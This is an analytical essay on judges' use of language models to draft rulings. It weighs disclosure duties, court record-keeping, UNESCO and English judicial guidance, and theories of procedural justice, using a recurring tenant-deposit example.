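In the tenant's case, honest pragmatic reasons would state that a language model drafted the ruling and that the judge adopted all of it without comparing it with the file. No judge would want to sign that, so the duty might help mainly beforehand, by giving her a reason to open the file. Hendrickx does expect it to make judges more careful. But a judge could also falsely write that she had checked the draft, or have the model write that for her. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), which is about administrative decisions, points out that AI can give an overworked official both a recommendation to rubber-stamp and the reasons for it. Such software can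 also fill in Hendrickx's list.

Hendrickx raises most of the objections to her own proposal, and ends unsure whether more explanation is the right remedy.

### What judges can be expected to write

Few judges could describe how a language model works, and a training course is unlikely to change that. But nobody needs to write a new description for each ruling. UNESCO's draft guidelines (2024), published for consultation, recommend that courts keep an online repository of their AI tools, updated at least once a year, that explains how each tool works, who uses it and for what. A judge could refer to the tool's entry. This would also deal with one of Hendrickx's worries, that judges would end up answering for products that companies had built.

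No repository can explain why the model's draft awarded the landlord 1,200 euros, and methods that explain a model after the fact are too unreliable to do it. A duty to give technical reasons for a particular draft would therefore mostly produce plausible but unreliable explanations signed by a judge, which is a good reason to drop that part of the proposal for language models. The duty to give pragmatic reasons can mostly stay, because a judge can report what she typed and what she kept without understanding the model. However, she may not know whether the output changed her first view, and she won't have formed one if she opened the draft before the file.

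A more practical difficulty is time. If the list takes five minutes per case, a judge with twenty cases a day spends 100 minutes on it, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. However, software could record the version and the prompts, and the tool's weaknesses and the judge's training are the same in every case. She would then only have to write what she adopted, whether it changed her mind and how she checked it, which could take about a minute if she had checked it.

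If she hadn't, the time goes into checking. Linna and Linna accept that double-checking may cancel out the time AI saves. They also mention a system for answering complaints in high-volume litigation that cut a lawyer's work from 16 hours to three or four minutes. That saving leaves plenty of time for checks, but a judge with 24 minutes per file has much less time to save.

Long disclosures can also hide what matters. Hendrickx cites research on information overload, in which people given too much detail miss the important parts or stop reading. If the tenant's four-page ruling came with three pages about software, she might not notice that the ruling never mentions her photograph. A short, separate note about the software would be better.

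Disclosing that a judge used AI, even just to correct punctuation, gives the losing party something new to complain about on appeal. Hendrickx reports that stricter duties to give reasons in Brazil and Mexico have led to frequent appeals over the reasoning alone. The worry is old. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, is said to have advised a man with no legal training who had to sit as a judge to give decisions without reasons, since the decisions would probably be right and the reasons certainly wrong.

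Legislators could require anyone who appeals over a judge's use of AI to show that the tool might have affected the outcome. Courts could then dismiss hopeless appeals quickly, though people could still file them. It would be harder to remove the incentive for judges to hide their use of AI. If judges who disclose it face more appeals than judges who don't, a duty that relies on self-reporting will mainly burden honest judges.

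The last of these objections, that deliberations are confidential, applies mostly to prompts. A judge who is inclined to believe the tenant may test that view by asking a model for the best arguments against the tenant. If the tenant read the prompt, she might well conclude that the judge was biased. Judges who expected the parties to read their prompts would also start writing them for show. So the parties probably shouldn't see them, but an appeal court could. Confidentiality is an odd argument from a judge who uses a public chatbot, because she has already shared her deliberations with a company. UNESCO's draft warns judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as available to everyone.

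### Whether judges face a lower standard

Judges need not reveal that they were tired or disliked a witness, and courts don't usually show the parties what a clerk drafted. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more disclosure when the help comes from a machine. Metikoš and Van Domselaar discuss a version of this argument by Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who call such demands a double standard. On this view, litigants contest the reasons in a judgment, not the judge's thought process, so an approximate account of a model's output should be enough for them. Miao (2022) similarly proposes that people should get as much information about an AI system as they would about a decision made entirely by a human.

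*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, in Internet Policy Review, discusses a related dispute about administrative decisions. Critics of comparing AI with human officials say that brain chemistry doesn't justify a decision, so it hardly matters that nobody can inspect it. They think the law is concerned with the considerations that actually moved the official. The article agrees that the law is concerned with justifications but, as its title indicates, doesn't accept that a machine's lack of motives rules out a legal explanation.

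Hendrickx avoids much of this dispute because she asks judges what they did with a tool. She doesn't ask for candour, the idea that judges should disclose their true motives, or at least give only reasons they believe in. Her question about whether the tool changed the judge's mind does come close to candour, though, and it is the one judges would have most reason to resist.

Some differences between a model and a clerk also justify asking judges to disclose more about a model. A clerk works for the court, and everyone knows that judges have clerks, but the parties can't guess that a company's model drafted their ruling. A model also repeats its errors in every court that uses it, so letting outsiders find them is more useful. And courts tolerate not knowing what a judge was thinking partly because they have no choice, but they can easily record everything that goes into a model and comes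 out of it.

The double-standard argument succeeds when the judge has assessed the case herself. Her reasons then justify the order as they would have without the tool, so the parties lose little if nobody can explain the model. The argument fails for the unread draft because it depends on a person having had reasons for the decision, and nobody had any in the tenant's case.

### Records instead of explanations

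The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues (2021) think many systems can't be explained usefully, either because most people lack the technical knowledge or because even experts can't interpret the mathematics. They propose that organisations make the whole process reviewable by keeping technical and organisational records, from the decision to buy a system to the consequences of using it, so that someone else can later reconstruct what happened. They also think most people care less about a model's inner workings than about what it was for, who did what, and what resulted.

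For the small-claims draft, the court would already hold the general records: why it bought the tool, who approved it, how it performed in tests, and what standing instructions it runs on. The record of the tenant's case would add:

- which version of the model generated the draft, when, and in response to which prompt
- which parts of the file the model received, and in what form
- the draft as the model generated it
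- which pages of the file the judge opened, and for how long
- any provisional outcome she entered before she saw the draft
- every difference between the draft and the ruling she signed.

Such a record might show that the draft appeared at 10.02, that the judge signed it unchanged at 10.05, and that she never opened page 41. The company that lost in Oristano needed this kind of evidence and couldn't get it. The record might also show that the software had converted the file to plain text and dropped every picture, which the model's own account of its reasons would probably not have included. The model would then never have received the photograph, and every other ruling in a case with photographs would be suspect too.

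Records also have gaps. A judge can open a page without reading it, or read a paper copy without the log recording it. The log shows who did what, but not why the model's draft favoured the landlord. A reviewer could investigate this by altering the file and generating the draft again, but only if the supplier still offers the same version of the model, which the court would have to require in the contract.

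The larger danger is surveillance. Court managers could use the logs to rank judges by speed, and a government could search the prompts to find judges it dislikes. To prevent this, the judiciary would have to hold the records itself and release them only to a reviewing court or disciplinary body. It might also require a party to point to a concrete defect in the ruling first, as South Africa's Labour Court did. The tenant could point to one, because the ruling ignores her photograph. But she would not know that a record exists unless the judge disclosed it in the ruling.

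### What contestation is for

How much more the court owes her depends on why it matters that she can contest the draft. Metikoš and Van Domselaar compare four theories of procedural justice, which give different answers.

| Theory | Why contestation matters | Must the explanation be faithful? | Use a simpler model at some cost in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It reduces the cost of errors | Only if that is worth the expense | Hardly ever |
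| Dworkin's rights-based theory | People have a right to a correct decision | Yes, or it won't reveal the errors | Not if wrong decisions become more likely |
| Dignitarian | People should take part as rational agents | No, if the reasons can be debated | No need |
| Relational | Courts should treat people as equals and listen to them | Not necessarily | No clear answer |

The utilitarian version comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner (the father of the Posner who tested GPT-4o on judges' cases). He wanted procedures that minimise the sum of two costs, those of wrong decisions and those of running the courts. If an explanation prevents an error in a share *s* of cases, an error costs society *h*, and the explanation costs *c* per case, then it is worth giving when

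*s* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose that an explanation prevents an error in one deposit case in 200 and that an error costs society 500 euros. That figure covers wider damage, such as landlords learning that they can keep deposits, and excludes the tenant's loss because the landlord gains the same amount. The explanation is then worth 2.50 euros per case, which justifies an automatic log that costs 1 euro but not five minutes of a judge's time, at perhaps 10 euros. The explanation is worth more if the tenant's complaint exposes a fault that affects thousands of drafts, because correcting it once prevents all those errors.

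The philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of balancing. He argued that if the law is on the tenant's side, she is entitled to win, and savings elsewhere don't make up for the wrong done to her if she loses. In his view, she has no right to the most accurate procedure possible, since voters may decide how much to spend on courts, but everyone should bear an equal risk of error. Courts that used poorly checked drafts only in small claims would violate this principle, because tenants would bear a risk that companies with larger disputes didn't.

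Dignitarians hold that a court must not treat a litigant as an object. They think the tenant should be able to argue about the reasons the judge gives for relying on the draft, which she can do even if those reasons don't reveal how the model works. The relational theory adds that people learn from a court's conduct whether it regards them as equals, so the explanation must make sense to the tenant. A technical account of neural networks would be useless to her. Meyerson and Mackenzie, two proponents of the relational theory, want authorities to listen attentively even when listening can't change the outcome.

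Both theories allow a court to give the tenant a polite, clear explanation that hides the real cause of the error. To avoid this, Metikoš and Van Domselaar combine the relational theory with a concern for correct outcomes. They ask what a litigant with little money and no expert could do with an explanation, and conclude that it should be specific and faithful, even if this sometimes means using a less accurate model. Escott (2025), in *Duty to give AI reasons*, calls explainability a non-negotiable requirement of procedural fairness. This position rules out the utilitarian calculation but doesn't settle which explanation people should get.

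The question about real litigants is the right one to ask, but Metikoš and Van Domselaar undervalue general explanations, ranking specific ones higher under all four theories. Yet the mass-scale errors that worry them most show up only across many cases. Few litigants could use error rates or test results themselves, but universities, bar associations and newspapers could, which is another argument for a public repository.

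### What courts ask of judges now

UNESCO's draft guidelines are the closest to Hendrickx's proposal, which draws on them. Under the draft, judges would name each tool and its version, disclose when they use generative AI to draft rulings, and mark its text with quotation marks and citations. They would also tell the parties how the system works, how it was trained, what its inputs were and how its output informed the decision. Courts would label documents as AI-assisted and record how a tool had created or changed them. The final guidelines have 15 principles and the draft had 13, so some of these details may not be in the final version.

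The rule about quotation marks works for a copied paragraph but not for much else. A judge who has rewritten a model's sentence three times can't say whether it is the model's or her own, and the rule would put the tenant's entire ruling in quotation marks.

England and Wales take nearly the opposite approach. The current text is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced the April version on 8 October. *AI and the judiciary*, by the law firm Wiggin, concludes that judges who follow the revised guidance and use AI as a "useful secondary tool" need not necessarily disclose this, even if the tool helped them prepare a judgment. But they must always read the underlying documents, and they are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. Hendrickx describes the English guidance as requiring disclosure,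 but she cites the 2023 edition.

If every judge followed the English guidance, the small-claims judge would have found the photograph and the tenant would have little reason to complain. But if a judge ignores it, nobody outside the court is likely to find out. The public loses something too. *AI for Assisting Judicial Decision-making* (2024), an article in the *Australian Law Journal*, argues that AI strains and perhaps breaks the two rules that put open justice into practice: public hearings and the duty to give reasons.

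Other guidance falls between these two. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice recommends that judges state whether generative AI contributed to the content or analysis of a decision. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that Brazil's National Council of Justice keeps judges responsible for the final decision. Under the National Council's Resolution 615 of 2025, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Automatic recording is close to what Cobbe and colleagues recommend, and it doesn't depend on the judge's honesty. But a party whose judge doesn't disclose the use has no reason to ask for an audit.

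### A spelling check, a summary and a draft

For a spelling check, the English approach seems best. Read literally, Hendrickx's list would require a judge to disclose her training and the program's weaknesses even if the program only corrected her spelling. Hendrickx thinks the duty should probably vary with the system but doesn't say how. Under all four theories, the tenant has little interest in knowing about spelling corrections. The only real risk is that a program which offers to improve the style also changes the meaning. If "may have caused the burn" becomes "caused the burn", the tenant loses on a point that the landlord had to prove. Saving the text before and after the edit is enough to trace such a change.

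A summary of the file should be disclosed more fully, because the judge may never see what it omits. Hendrickx and UNESCO would have the judge disclose the summary and describe how she used it. A judge who follows the English guidance also reads the documents, so she could use a summary without disclosing it. It would be more useful to send the parties the summary before the judge decides and ask them what is missing. The tenant would quickly notice that it leaves out her photograph, without needing to know anything about the model. Metikoš and Van Domselaar mention a similar idea from Zarsky (2013), who thinks involving outsiders can uncover mistakes that a system's users and developers have missed.

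This would probably satisfy a utilitarian, because it takes few resources, and a relational theorist, because it gives the tenant a real chance to be heard. It would add some days to the case, and people who don't answer letters would gain nothing from it, so the court shouldn't treat silence as agreement. It also doesn't work for every summary. A summary that only describes the file reveals nothing about the judge's thinking, but if she asked for the weak points in the tenant's case, the result is part of her deliberations.

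The positions differ most when a language model drafts the decisive reasoning. Hendrickx and UNESCO would require full disclosure. The English exemption arguably doesn't apply, because a text that settles whether the tenant caused the burn is more than a secondary tool. Cobbe and colleagues' approach would require the complete record. Metikoš and Van Domselaar want a specific and faithful explanation, which nobody can yet reliably give for a language model, so their position would in effect ban this use.

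If a court doesn't ban AI drafting, it has to replace the missing explanation, and the best substitute is the judge's own reasoning. The judge could enter a provisional outcome before opening the draft and write the paragraph on the decisive question herself. In the tenant's case, that paragraph would be a few sentences on when the burn appeared and what the photograph shows. The ruling would state that a model had drafted the rest, and the log would be available on appeal. She could still bluff, but the log would show whether she had opened page 41 before writing about it.

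The court could also send the parties the whole draft before the judge signs it. Some courts in California already publish tentative rulings before a hearing so lawyers can argue against them. The tenant could then point to her photograph before the order became final, without paying for an appeal. But a provisional text would already have gone out under the judge's name, and she might read the tenant's reply with a less open mind than she would have read the file.
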